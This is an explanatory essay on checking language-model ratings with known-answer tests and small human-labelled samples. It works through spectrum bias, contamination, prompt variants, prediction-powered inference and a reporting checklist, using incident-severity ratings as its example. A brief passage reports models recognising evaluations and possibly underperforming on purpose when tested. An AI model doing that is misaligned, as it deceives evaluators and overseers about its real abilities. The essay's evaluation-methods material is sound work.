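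Tripling a test's odds ratio raises its apparent accuracy by much less than a factor of three. A test that is right about 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling the ratio to 48 makes the test look right about 87% of the time. The apparent share of wrong results falls from 20% to 13%, which could easily change a decision about whether to use the test.

Einhauser and colleagues produced the bias on purpose. They used blood samples from 856 people in a German county to compare several COVID antibody tests with a laboratory measurement of how well each sample blocked the virus. Then they removed the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100, which left only the clearly positive and clearly negative ones. They chose these cut-offs in advance and ran the analysis once, to avoid searching for a dramatic example.

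Without the unclear samples, every test had higher sensitivity, meaning it detected a larger share of the positive samples. One test rose nearly 10 percentage points from 85.3%, another rose about 7 points to 100%, and the best rose only 2 points from 97.2%. These results were close to the manufacturers' published figures.

The effect can be small. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reports an AUC of 0.90 for trials whose comparison groups included healthy people and 0.85 for trials that compared only ill people. The AUC is the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen person with the disease above a randomly chosen person without it. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change after leaving out studies that included people not suspected of having the disease.

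Some measures of accuracy can improve while others get worse. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common typically misses more cases where the disease is rare, but also raises fewer false alarms among healthy people. The company therefore can't correct its test results by subtracting a standard amount. It would have to find out how its model behaves on less obvious reports.

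### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Leaving out the unclear cases affects the score on a set of known-answer tests much as it did in the antibody study. Models' risk estimates showed a related pattern, agreeing with experts near a known starting figure and diverging from them at figures further away.

An antibody test responds to the same substance in every sample, so we can expect it to miss small amounts. A language model may rely on different features in different reports, so its accuracy doesn't have to decline steadily as cases become less clear. It may even do worse on a clear case than on an ordinary one. The model in the worked example rated a broken hip above a sprained wrist but badly misjudged a fire drill that every officer considered trivial.

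The laboratory measurement also established the status of the unclear blood samples. The company has no such measurement for the report about the stuck valve. If the model and an officer disagree about that report, either could be wrong, so lower agreement on unclear cases may partly reflect doubtful human answers.

Unlike an antibody test, a language model may also have been trained on the test cases or on text about them, and it may behave differently in testing than in ordinary use.

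### Recalling a settled answer

Language models learn from text in which people have stated their settled opinions many times. A model can therefore classify running out of toner as trivial by applying the usual verdict, without having seen the company's toner report before or considering what happened. That verdict is correct and useful, but the valve report has no usual verdict, so the model has to weigh what happened against what nearly happened.

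The company can check for this with a case in which the familiar verdict is wrong. For example, the printer that makes hazard labels runs out of toner, so two drums of chemicals go unlabelled and a worker stores them side by side. The chemicals would react violently if they leaked. Every officer would rate this well above 10, so a model that still gives it a 5 is probably responding to the mention of toner.

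A model may already have seen the test case itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws may have affected the results, so it built a new version using flaws from June to August 2026. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the release, the model scored 39.0% on the new version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the original and 11.5% on the new one.

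The models may have partly remembered the older flaws, which could explain drops this large, or the newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need old and new flaws that take human experts about the same time to exploit. A similar question arose earlier with GPT-3. Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models* that researchers who gave the model examples in a prompt left open whether it learned an unfamiliar task from them or recognised one from its training.

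### When one cue is enough

A model that responds only to dramatic writing would rate both the tank explosion and the toner report correctly. So would a model that responds to any other single sign of a serious incident, such as an evacuation.

A very crude model could give 95 to any report that mentions a death and 5 to all others, and it would pass both tests. But if 20 of the company's 40,000 reports mention a death, the model would give the other 39,980 the same rating, so it couldn't distinguish a sprained wrist from a broken hip or a stuck valve.

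Signs of severity often conflict in ordinary reports. The valve report is calm and mentions no injury, but describes something that could have killed people. A tester can also design clear cases with conflicting signs, such as the fire drill and the flatly written report of the worker who suffocated.

### Cases that look like tests

A real incident report may have abbreviations, irrelevant details and badly filled-in fields. An invented one is often short and tidy, with a single striking fact, so a model could treat it differently.

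Models sometimes recognise tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the safety document OpenAI published with those models, quotes the document's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. One reason to distrust total scores on safety benchmarks, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, is that models may deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

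These concerns come from tests of safety and behaviour, where a model might have a reason to act differently under observation. It is much less clear that a model would rate a toner report more carefully because it suspected a test. For the company, the more important explanation may simply be that short, tidy reports are easier to read correctly than long, messy ones.

The company can test for both at once. It picks some real reports whose severity every officer agrees on and invents others of the same severity. If the model does well on the invented reports and badly on the real ones, its results on the invented reports overstate its ability, whatever the cause. The company can also mix the two kinds and ask a separate model to pick out the invented reports. If that model nearly always succeeds, the model that rates severity could probably recognise them too.

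### Small changes to a prompt

A model can also pass a clear case and fail a slightly different version of it. Dong and colleagues built IFEVAL++ to measure this. It adds nine variants to each of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Three variants reword the prompt, three add an instruction that doesn't conflict with the original, and three change the requirement or the task.

GPT-5, the best of the 46 models in the study, met the requirements of 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of them. On the same two measures, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 58.0% and 22.2%.

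These falls could occur even if the variants were no harder than the original prompts, because a model that must pass all ten prompts has ten chances to fail. If it passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, with independent results, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures clustered on certain prompts. Still, a single pass can hide failures. GPT-5 failed at least one close variant of about 18% of the original prompts it passed.

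The results also depended on the type of change. The table shows the share of prompts for which GPT-5 passed the original and all three variants of a given type.

| Type of variant | Original and three variants all passed |
|---|---|
| Rewording | 90.4% |
| Changed requirement or task | 88.7% |
| Additional instruction | 86.5% |

Rewording did the least damage, so the company should vary more than the phrasing of its test reports. It could add a harmless complication, such as a second minor incident in the same report, and check that the rating stays correct.

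Asking a model which prompts it will fail is unlikely to help. Dong and colleagues had two smaller models state how confident they were of following each prompt, then tested how well that confidence separated the prompts they followed from those they did not. The AUC was 0.55 for one model and 0.52 for the other, where guessing gives 0.5. A statistical model trained on the two models' internal activity scored about 0.76, but many users of commercial models cannot see that activity.

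### Requests with something missing

Some requests leave out information that the answer depends on. Bao and colleagues included 19 of these in a set of 91 prompts designed to be difficult for models. In one, a form has a field for a film's "Initial Exhibition Date", but the film has separate dates for a festival premiere, a cinema release, an online event and streaming. The model should ask what the field means or say that the date is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash entered the date of the online event.

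Two language models shared the grading of the answers as fully aware of the problem, partly aware or failed. To check these judges, three researchers independently graded 50 of the answers without seeing the judges' grades. The table compares the judges' grades with the researchers' majority grade.

| Type of prompt | Answers | Judge matched the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting objectives | 18 | 88.9% |
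| Disagreement among the people affected | 18 | 88.9% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 14 | 71.4% |
| All | 50 | 84.0% |

The judges were wrong on 4 of the 14 ambiguous cases and 4 of the other 36. If they were equally accurate on both, chance would produce a difference at least this large in this direction about 14% of the time, so the audit is only weak evidence that they are less accurate on ambiguous cases.

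Doubtful human answers can't explain the lower figure, because the three researchers agreed perfectly on how the model should handle the ambiguous prompts. They required it to ask or hold back, but the judges tended to reward responses that gave a caveat and then a definite answer, a difference that the 84% alone doesn't show.

### Choosing between research proposals

For some tasks, even the clear cases are hard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to choose the one that a researcher scored higher.

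Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would match 77%. The pairs exclude close calls, since a researcher had to feel strongly confident about both proposals and score them at least two points apart. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

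The labels are still imperfect, which lowers the score that even an excellent judge could get. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and the labels and the other researchers are right about which one equally often, with independent errors. To agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, label errors reduce the measured gap between the researchers and Fable 5 from about 23 percentage points to 17.

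The 60% may also be partly luck. The study tested 19 models, and if they had all guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

Models also struggled with different pairs than researchers did. Other researchers matched the labels 82% of the time when two proposals answered the same research question and 76% when they answered different questions. Fable 5 did worse on same-question pairs, matching the labels 31% of the time compared with 69% on the others, though there were only 18 same-question pairs. A likely reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the accuracy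 of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

The labels have another weakness. A reader of *TASTE* commented that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models could not search the web. Both might have judged better with more time and information.

### Series from clear to nearly unclear cases

A tester can learn more by including cases whose answers are only just clear. The company can write a series of reports about the same fall on the stairs, ending in a bruise, a sprained wrist, a broken wrist, a broken hip, permanent paralysis or death, instead of comparing only a sprained wrist with a death. The officers agree on the order, and the series shows how close in severity two reports have to be before the model puts them in the wrong order.

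If the officers can also agree roughly on the size of the gaps, the company can estimate the size of the model's random error. Suppose it writes 40 unrelated pairs that the officers place about 20 points apart, and the model orders 33 of them correctly, or 82.5%. Turning the earlier formula around gives

σ = *d* ÷ (√2 × *z*)

where *z* is the value at which Φ(*z*) equals the share of correct orders. For 82.5%, *z* is about 0.93, so σ is about 15. With only 40 pairs, the true value could be anywhere from about 10 to 30, and the company would need more pairs at several different gaps to narrow the range. Forty pairs at 90 points apart would hardly narrow it at all, because a model with an error of 15 and one with an error of 30 would both order nearly all of them correctly.

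Researchers have used similar series to test people. In one experiment, police examiners tried to identify who had taken a drug. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reports that the examiners were less accurate at low doses than at high ones for every drug tested at more than one dose. The published accuracy figures emphasised doses three and six times the usual prescription.

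The series has to include cases that the model fails, or it can't show where the failures begin. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task can take a person before the model, without writing out its reasoning, succeeds only half the time. The best estimate is 7.2 hours, but the range runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so those ten give little information about where it would start to fail.

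Accuracy may also be uneven along the series. When Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in their prompts in steps of ten, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could cause Qwen3-8B to fail many prompts it had passed. A tester who tried only 200, 400 and 600 words might have inferred a smooth trend from three lucky results. Repeating each step with several different stories helps prevent one odd result from distorting the trend.

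The order of cases that makes sense to people may not match how difficult they are for the model, as the pairs of research proposals showed. A tester with results from many models can instead use those results to estimate the difficulty of each case. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues apply this idea, which underlies item response theory, to eight safety benchmarks. A company that uses a single model can't do this, but it can build several series, each based on a different factor, because a model that handles injuries well may still fail on the amount of a chemical spilled or on near misses.

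The series can also extend only as far as the officers agree. They may all agree that a stuck valve with no automatic cut-off is worse than one with a cut-off, but be unable to say whether it is worse than a broken hip. If the model's errors grow steadily up to that point, they probably persist beyond it, but the company would be extrapolating to a range where most of its target cases may lie.

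## What does a small amount of human data add?

To learn how the model does on ordinary reports, the company has to pay people to rate some of them. Researchers disagree about when to do this and whether anyone should trust a model's ratings without human ratings.

### Human data first, or cheap tests first

Psychologists who study language need ratings of thousands of words, such as how familiar or concrete each one is. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) explain how to get these ratings from a language model. Their first step is to collect validation data, preferably human ratings. Their "golden rule" is never to trust estimates that haven't been validated, even if the same program worked well last time.

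Conde and colleagues give several reasons for checking a model's word ratings against human ones. A small coding error can ruin the output of a sensible method. A model sometimes skips a word, perhaps because it is taboo, which can match every later rating to the wrong word. Success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on another. The more expensive GPT-4.5 also produced worse word ratings than GPT-4o. Errors can be systematic, as when GPT-4 rated words with opposite meanings as too similar. If a model's ratings match a published set, it may have seen that set in training, so Conde and colleagues recommend collecting some new human ratings as well.

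Neumann and colleagues would run their early-stage checks first and pay for large-scale validation against human data only if a model passes them all. The evidence on simulated opinions is mixed, so a team that pays for human data at the outset may spend money carefully evaluating something that was never going to work. Hansen doubts that human labels are a sound standard and would do without them, partly because an estimated 33% to 46% of crowdworkers use language models to do such tasks. Conde and colleagues also worry about this, and suggest checking whether a rater's answers match a popular chatbot's more closely than they match other people's.

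Hansen's position conflicts with that of Conde and colleagues. Conde and colleagues disagree less with Neumann and colleagues, because neither group treats passing cheap tests as enough. They differ mainly about when to collect human ratings, and much of that difference comes from how much time or money the ratings take. Conde and colleagues estimate that a person can rate 1,000 words an hour, so twelve people could each rate 2,000 words in a total of 24 hours. With so little work needed, there is little reason to wait, especially as the ratings also help with choosing a prompt. Having lawyers grade model-written legal work cost about $1,600 a task, so ruling out a bad model with a cheap test first can save most of the budget.

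The need for human data also depends on the stakes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts model ratings in place of human ones where errors do little harm and the quality being rated is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety assessments. Rating accident severity is a safety assessment, so the company should buy human labels before it relies on the model's ratings. It should run its known-answer tests first because they cost almost nothing.

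### Fifty random reports

Human labels for a random sample of the target cases are the most useful ones to collect first. Suppose the company draws 50 of its 40,000 reports at random. Three officers rate each report separately, without seeing the model's rating, and the company averages their ratings. It counts an error whenever the model's rating is more than 15 points from that average, and finds five errors.

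The estimated error rate is 10%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 3.3% to 21.8%, or about 1,300 to 8,700 reports. The table compares this with a perfect score on 50 extreme cases, using the earlier formula for a run of passes.

| Evidence | Error rate at 95% confidence | Reports it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random reports, 5 errors | 3.3% to 21.8% | All 40,000 |
| 50 varied extreme reports, no errors | At most 5.8% | Extreme reports only |

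The second row looks better and is worth much less. If extreme reports make up a tenth of the files, the 50 passes leave the other nine tenths untested. As far as this evidence goes, the error rate over all the files could be as high as

0.1 × 5.8% + 0.9 × 100% ≈ 91%

Nobody would expect it to be that high, but any reason to expect a lower figure would have to come from another source. The random sample gives a figure that looks worse but applies to the reports the company cares about.

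The interval is wide, and narrowing it takes many more labels. With 200 labels and 20 errors, it would still run from about 6% to 15%. Whether 50 labels are enough depends on the decision. They are enough if the company can tolerate an error rate of 30%, but not if it can tolerate only 8%.

The officers' own disagreement limits what any comparison can show. Conde and colleagues suggest starting with about 12 raters and measuring the reliability of their average, which is roughly the correlation to expect with the average from another such group. If it is 0.8, even a perfect model would correlate with the ratings at only √0.8, or 0.89. To raise the reliability from *r* to 0.8, the number of raters has to grow by a factor of

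0.8 × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*r* × (1 − 0.8))

For a reliability of 0.6, the multiplier is 2.7, so a study that would otherwise need 12 raters needs 32. (The guide gives 1.6 and about 19 raters for the same example, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) A company with only six safety officers doesn't have enough raters, so it should report how much the officers disagreed.

### Where to spend extra labels

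The next labels can go to the reports where the model is most likely to be wrong. If a graded series has shown that the model's ratings become unreliable around near misses, the officers can rate more of those. Disagreement between models is another sign that a rating may be wrong. *When Models Disagree* (2026) used four models to interpret public comments, sorted the comments by how the models disagreed, and had a person label 40 of them without seeing the models' answers. It recommends directing human effort to comments on which the models still differ after seeing one another's readings.

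Labeling reports chosen this way finds errors efficiently but gives a misleading error rate unless the company weights the labels. Suppose two models disagree on 4,000 of the 40,000 reports, and the officers label 50 reports from that group and 50 from the rest.

| Group | Share of all reports | Errors in 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 10% | 20 (40%) |
| Models agree | 90% | 2 (4%) |

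Counting all 100 labels together gives an error rate of 22%. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the files, which gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%. The company can do this only if it recorded how it picked the reports. If it chose each new report based on earlier labels, it needs more complicated methods, because most standard ones assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

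Leaving out the reports on which the models agree would be a mistake, because the models can all be wrong. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback on students' programs, and more than a quarter of the bad feedback was missed by all 14.

### Correcting 40,000 ratings with 50 labels

The same random sample can also correct the model's ratings as a group, for example when the company wants the average severity of all its incidents. The model's 40,000 ratings give a precise average, but it may be biased. The officers' 50 ratings avoid that bias but are too few to give a precise average. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines both sets of ratings to estimate the average.

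| Ratings | Average |
|---|---|
| Model, all 40,000 reports | 31 |
| Model, the 50 labelled reports | 33 |
| Officers, the same 50 reports | 27 |

On the 50 reports that both rated, the model is 6 points too high on average. Because those reports are a random sample, 6 is also a fair estimate of how much too high it is on the rest. The company subtracts it from the model's overall average and gets 31 − 6 = 25. In symbols, if *f* stands for the model's ratings and *y* for the officers', the corrected average is

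mean of *f* over all reports − mean of (*f* − *y*) over the labelled reports

The answer differs from the officers' average of 27 because the sample happened to contain slightly worse incidents than the files as a whole. The model rated those 50 reports 2 points higher than it rated reports in general, and the calculation adjusts for that difference.

The benefit is a narrower interval. Suppose the officers' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of their 50 ratings is then uncertain by about 5.5 points either way (1.96 × 20 ÷ √50). The uncertainty in the corrected average depends mainly on how much the model's error varies from report to report. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the uncertainty is only about 2.8 points. The 40,000 model ratings add almost nothing to this uncertainty. Without the model, the company would have needed about 200 ratings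 from officers to do as well.

A model can be badly biased and still be useful here. If it rated every report exactly 30 points too high, the bias could be corrected exactly, because the error never varies. Errors that vary unpredictably between reports make the correction less precise. If the model's ratings had the same spread as the officers' but a correlation with them of only 0.3, the error would have a standard deviation of nearly 24, and the corrected average would be less precise than the average of the officers' ratings alone.

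A later version of the method, PPI++, deals with this by giving the model a weight λ:

mean of *y* over the labelled reports + λ × (mean of *f* over all reports − mean of *f* over the labelled reports)

With λ = 0 the formula does not use the model's outputs, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. When there are far more unlabelled reports than labelled ones, the best λ is the covariance of *f* and *y* divided by the variance of *f*.

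*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ is guaranteed to improve on the labels alone only when the sample is large. The original PPI++ paper had claimed that it always would. The company has to estimate λ from the same few labels, and an error in λ adds to the uncertainty. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. Using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues therefore analyse a version that estimates λ on one half of the labels, applies it to the other half, and then swaps them. This raises the minimum correlation for 50 labels to 0.21.

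An average over all reports can also hide that a model does well on most cases and very badly on some. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that adding more predictions in that situation can make an estimate worse, and proposes using them selectively. The correction also leaves individual ratings unchanged, so after subtracting 6 points from the average, the company still doesn't know whether the valve report should be rated 15 or 70.

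### Yes-or-no judgments

When the model gives a yes or no, there is an older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, meaning models that grade the output of other models. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of true cases it marks "yes", and its specificity, the share of false cases it marks "no":

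true share = (share marked "yes" + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the company's model marks 30% of the reports as serious, and its sensitivity on labelled reports is 90% and its specificity 80%. The true share of serious reports is then (0.3 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 14%. More than half of the reports the model marks as serious are not serious, even though it classifies at least 80% of each kind correctly.

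Unlike prediction-powered inference, the Rogan-Gladen correction can still work when serious reports are deliberately overrepresented in the labelled sample. If serious reports are rare, the company may label equal numbers of serious and minor ones. The model would mark 55% of that sample as serious when the truth is 50%, so prediction-powered inference would subtract only 5 points and give 25%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 14%, as long as the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled sample as in the files.

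Neither method helps much when the judge is mediocre. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula by which 50 random labels and the original prediction-powered method would give the company's 14% a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 10 points for the labels alone. The best possible λ would reduce it to about 8. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction did not beat a direct human estimate from the same number of labels for any of the seven. Their condition implies that, when half the cases are true, a judge has to be right about 85% of the time on both true and false cases before the correction helps. One judge met the condition on an easier benchmark.

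### If the labelled cases were the clear ones

If a company uses the 50 known-answer cases it already has as its labelled sample, none of the methods above will work, because the correction assumes that errors on the labelled reports resemble errors on the rest.

In the severity example, suppose the model scores the clear cases only 1 point too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The corrected average is then 31 − 1 = 30, with a margin of about 0.6 points either way. The random sample gave 25, with a margin of 2.8. The company gets a much narrower interval around a figure that is probably 5 points too high, and it can't detect the error from the calculation alone.

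The Rogan-Gladen correction has the same problem. On clear cases, the model's sensitivity and specificity might both be 99%, and the estimated share of serious reports would then be 29.6% instead of 14%. The correction still works if the sample has the wrong mixture of serious and minor reports, but not if both kinds are unusually easy to recognise, which is another example of spectrum bias.

Tuning the prompt on the labelled reports causes a similar problem, because the model's errors on those reports become smaller than its errors elsewhere. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) uses each scarce label either to train a model or to correct it, but not both.

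The officers' ratings also have to be the right standard. If all the officers underrate near misses, the correction will pull the model's average toward their mistake.

### Correcting a panel of judges

Jain and colleagues used human labels to correct judges on a larger scale. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the feedback that people had labelled valid, but rejected less than 25% of the feedback labelled invalid.

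If *g* is the share of a model's feedback that is valid, *a* is the share of valid feedback a judge accepts and *r* is the share of invalid feedback it rejects, the judge should approve a share of

*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*)

With *a* at 96% and *r* at 25%, a writer whose feedback is 93% valid gets an approval rate of 94.5%, and one whose feedback is 86.5% valid gets 93.2%, so a real difference of 6.5 points shrinks to 1.4. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 196 pairs of writer and judge at once, using the human labels to constrain the estimates. They then predicted *g* for writers whose labels they had left out of the fit.

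| Method | Largest error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing answers | 4.8 |
| Reject if any four judges object, after repairs | 2.8 |
| Fitted equation, no human labels | 15.8 |
| Fitted equation, five labelled datasets | 1.2 |

The fitted equation is useless without human labels, but even one labelled dataset made it about as good as the best vote. The last row makes it look better than it is. Five of the six datasets were used for fitting, which left only one for each test, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors and the 2.8 is the largest of them. Five of the six writers also had nearly the same share of valid feedback, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each writer's share from the plain average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The method roughly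 halves that error, a real but modest gain.

Most companies would not consider this a small amount of human data. Each dataset contains between about 870 and 1,230 labelled comments, and labelling the five datasets that the team added took about 200 hours. Labelling is worth the effort when a team can keep reusing the labels to compare many models.

Reusing one set of human labels across models requires each judge to be equally accurate on every model's output, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction based on one shared set of labels widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.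 The judge could distinguish Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones moderately well but could hardly do so for Gemma. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

The company is in an easier position, because its officers rate incidents rather than a model's answers. If it switches models, it can run the new one on the same labelled reports and calculate a new correction.

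### Simulated research participants

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to experiments in which language models stand in for people. Heuristic validation gathers evidence that a model behaves like people and then treats the two as interchangeable, while statistical calibration uses human responses to correct the model's. Known-answer tests are a form of heuristic validation. Hullman and colleagues consider such evidence useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

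One of their examples shows how heuristic evidence can mislead. Cui and colleagues reran 156 published studies with simulated participants, and the best model reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. However, the simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A tester who checked only known effects would have seen the high reproduction rate but missed these extra effects, much as a tester with no gold items would have missed the faults of GPT-3.5.

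High accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a result by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen because errors can depend on the thing being studied. Suppose 20% of incidents are serious at each of two plants, and the model labels 90% of the reports correctly at both. At the first plant, supervisors write dramatically and all the model's errors are false alarms, so it labels 30% of incidents serious. At the second, they write flatly and all its errors are misses, so it labels 10% serious. The first plant then looks three times as dangerous as the second, and finding out why would take human labels for a random sample of reports from each plant, because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses.

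Calibration has produced small gains so far. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have, a gain of about 13%. In another, which started with 100 human responses, the gain was up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate a model's bias would be just as happy using that data alone, and often the answer will be yes. They expect larger gains when models label texts, where people agree more, than when models predict what a person will say. This favours the company, which is labelling incident reports, but its officers' disagreements make this harder than most labelling tasks.

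Known-answer tests and human data are mostly complementary. The tests can rule out a bad model and suggest where to look for errors, but any claim about how often the model is wrong, or about the true average, needs human labels from the target cases.

### A staged workflow

1. **Run the known-answer tests.** The officers write their expectations down and check the tests with planted errors. If the model fails, the company finds the cause and fixes it or stops, having spent almost nothing on labels.
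2. **Label a small random sample.** About 50 target cases, rated by people who can't see the model's answers, show whether the error rate is closer to 5% or 40%. The company decides beforehand what rate it can accept.
3. **Look for the errors.** Extra labels go to cases where models disagree, where a graded series began to fail, or that resemble the errors in the random sample. The company can use all the labels collected so far to improve the prompt.
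4. **Label a fresh random sample.** If the prompt has changed, the earlier sample no longer gives a fair estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many labels to buy on a given budget.
5. **Estimate, and correct if it helps.** The company calculates the error rate and any averages it needs, with and without the model's ratings. If the correction hardly narrows the interval, it uses the human figures.
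6. **Keep checking.** The known-answer tests run again after every change to the model or prompt. New random labels follow at intervals, because the incidents themselves may change.

For some questions, such as the success rate of a future cyberattack, nobody can supply the labels for the second stage. The work then stops after the first stage, and the estimates remain exploratory no matter how many tests the model has passed.

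### What to disclose

Fiedler ends with a checklist for reporting the results of LLM judges, including the advice to weaken a claim when the judge turns out to be poor. A report on known-answer tests and human labels should give similar details:

- the model version, the full prompt, the settings and the date
- who wrote the expected answers, on what basis, and whether they had seen any output
- every test that failed, and every test that someone changed or dropped afterwards, with the reason
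- how many prompts and models the team tried before the one it reports
- how the team chose the labelled cases, and what share of the target cases each group represents
- who labelled them, how many people rated each case, how far they disagreed, and whether they could see the model's answers
- which labels the team used to improve the prompt and which it kept for the final estimate
- the error rate on the random sample, with its interval, kept apart from the score on the known-answer tests
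- whether averages and totals are raw or corrected, by what method, and what the human labels alone would give
- for yes-or-no judgments, the sensitivity and specificity, measured separately for each model or group in a comparison
- the kinds of target case for which the team has neither a known answer nor a label
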